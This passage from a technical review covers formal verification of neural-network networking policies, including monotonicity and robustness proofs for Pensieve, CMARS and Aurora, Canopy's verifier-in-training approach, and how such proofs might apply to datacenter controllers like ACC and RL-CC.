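| Policy | Properties | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (video bitrate) | Higher throughput or more buffered video shouldn't lower the bitrate much; robustness | Most questions decided on the middle 60 to 80 percent of each input's range; many more undecided on the full range |
| CMARS (radio capacity for groups of mobile users) | More demand from other groups shouldn't raise a group's share much; a worse signal shouldn't lower it much; robustness | One solver decided every question for policies with two hidden layers; it left some undecided for three |
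| Aurora (sending rate) | Fewer losses or lower delay shouldn't turn an increase into a decrease; robustness | All three properties proved on the middle 70 percent; all three refuted on the full range |

For Aurora's full range, only one solver found the counterexamples, and the other two ran out of time. Using several solvers also helped with Pensieve. Of the questions that any solver answered for the larger version, about 60 percent were answered by only one.

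Some counterexamples were severe. In a lightly loaded network, changing CMARS's inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 blocks of radio capacity. Ordinary measurement noise could change the inputs by more than 0.001.

Smaller policies were easier to verify. Reducing Pensieve from about 103,000 to 27,000 parameters left its reward almost unchanged and cut the number of undecided questions by about 45 percent. Zangooei and colleagues also checked Pensieve at several points in its training, and some properties that held at one point failed later. A controller that keeps learning on live traffic, as ACC does, would need a new proof after every update.

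The percentages in the table overstate how much of Aurora's input space the proofs cover. Aurora has nine inputs in this experiment, and the middle 70 percent of each input's range makes up $0.7^9$, or about 4 percent, of all combinations. If the trimming removes both ends of each range, as it does for Pensieve, the proofs would also exclude a healthy network with no loss and no queue, because those conditions lie at the ends of the measured ranges.

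### Canopy: a verifier inside training

If verification fails after training, an operator may have to train a new policy and hope that it passes. Canopy, which lost less utilisation than Orca in CCLab's tests, instead uses a verifier during training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the *Canopy* paper, describes the method.

Canopy modifies Orca, whose neural network outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1 and sets the sending window to $2^{2a}$ times the one CUBIC suggests. The window is therefore between one quarter and four times the size of CUBIC's. In the main version of Canopy, which puts delay on a scale from 0 to 1, the window must not grow if recent delays were all at least 0.75, and must not shrink if they were all at most 0.25.

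At each training step, the verifier keeps the latest measurements of throughput, loss and so on, but replaces the recent delays with the whole range in the condition. It then calculates interval bounds on the change in the window. A yes-or-no result would give training little to learn from while most policies still fail, so Canopy uses the share of the interval that meets the condition. If the window could change by anything from −6 to +2 packets and must not grow, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Training then maximises

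$$(1-\lambda)\,R+\lambda\,V$$

where $R$ is Orca's usual reward, $V$ is the total verifier score, and $\lambda$ is 0.25 in the chosen version. To tighten the bounds, Canopy splits each delay range into five parts. This made training nearly five times slower.

Yang and colleagues tested Canopy on 22 emulated links, 18 with artificial changes in bandwidth and 4 based on real recordings. They could prove that Canopy met the high-delay condition at 50 to 66 percent of time steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as for Orca, and the low-delay condition at 62 to 71 percent. When Orca trained on its usual reward alone, its reward rose but its verifier score fell, so it became less reliable even as its average performance improved.

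Canopy's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7 to 38 percent lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29 to 78 percent lower with large ones. However, its utilisation was 7.5 percent lower on the recorded links with large buffers. Giving the verifier more weight reduced delay further but wasted more bandwidth. In CCLab's tests, Canopy had longer delays than Orca in normal conditions, so the improvement may depend on the links or the version of Canopy tested.

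Yang and colleagues also tested a separate version trained to tolerate measurement errors. When they added random errors of up to 5 percent to the delay measurements, its utilisation fell by at most 2 percent, compared with up to 18 percent for Orca.

At high delay, a third to a half of Canopy's decisions still had no proof. Some of these may satisfy the condition anyway, since interval bounds can be too loose to show it. More importantly, each proof holds only for the throughput and loss measured at that step. A change in traffic would change these measurements, so the share of proved decisions could fall when the operator most needs the proofs.

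### Correct decisions with poor results

A policy can satisfy a property at every step and still perform badly. Zangooei and colleagues note that a policy which always chooses the same action passes any test of monotonicity or robustness.

Even a sensible property may be too weak. Suppose traffic arrives at 110 Gbps on a 100 Gbps link, and the policy lowers the total rate by 0.1 percent every 10 microseconds. The policy always satisfies the property "slow down when delay is high". But the rate takes almost a millisecond to fall to 100 Gbps, and by then the queue holds nearly 600 KB. With cuts of 1 percent, the queue would reach only about 60 KB. A property could require a minimum cut, but the right size depends on how many flows are competing, which a sender can't observe.

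The property itself can also be wrong. In one of REGUARD's scenarios, Sage lost most of its throughput because it slowed down when losses rose, even though congestion wasn't causing them. This behaviour would have passed verification against the safe-sounding property "slow down when losses rise".

### Why a proof can survive a change in traffic

In response to the concern about single decisions, Zangooei and colleagues argue that their properties cover every situation that leads to inputs in the stated range. If a policy provably slows down when measured delay rises, it does so whether the cause is a long flow, an incast or an attacker's traffic, regardless of how often each occurred in training. This guarantee, which no test on recorded traffic can provide, is the best argument for verification where workloads change.

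Verification works best for properties that require the right response whatever caused the change in the network. Rising delay usually calls for a lower sending rate, even if the ideal cut varies, whereas packet loss can call for opposite responses depending on its cause. The proof also covers only measured delay, so it doesn't help if someone makes a congested path look empty.

New traffic may still push measurements outside the range covered by the proof. An operator could clip each input, so that the neural network receives the highest value in that range whenever the true value is higher. The proof then covers every input the neural network can receive, but the policy can no longer distinguish between queue lengths above the maximum.

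Some properties may not need a proof. For example, a single check at run time could block any increase in Canopy's window when delay is high. Training with the condition still helps, because the policy learns to perform well within it. Robustness is harder to enforce with such a check, because it concerns how the policy would have responded to slightly different measurements.

### Verifying datacenter controllers

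None of these studies examined ACC or RL-CC, and the two would pose very different problems. ACC chooses among 600 to 700 marking settings. An operator might want a proof that a longer queue never leads ACC to choose a higher $K_{\min}$, the queue length at which marking starts. Checking every forbidden pair of settings separately, as diffRL does, would take more than 170,000 checks, so a practical proof would have to group the settings.

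RL-CC looks much easier to verify, because its policy on the network card is a small set of shallow decision trees whose values add up to the output. For any range of inputs, adding up the largest value each tree can return gives an upper bound on the rate change. Splitting the range at the trees' thresholds makes the bound exact. This check would cover the policy that runs on the card, including rare states where the trees match the original neural network poorly. Outsiders could try this with the published RL-CC network and distillation script.
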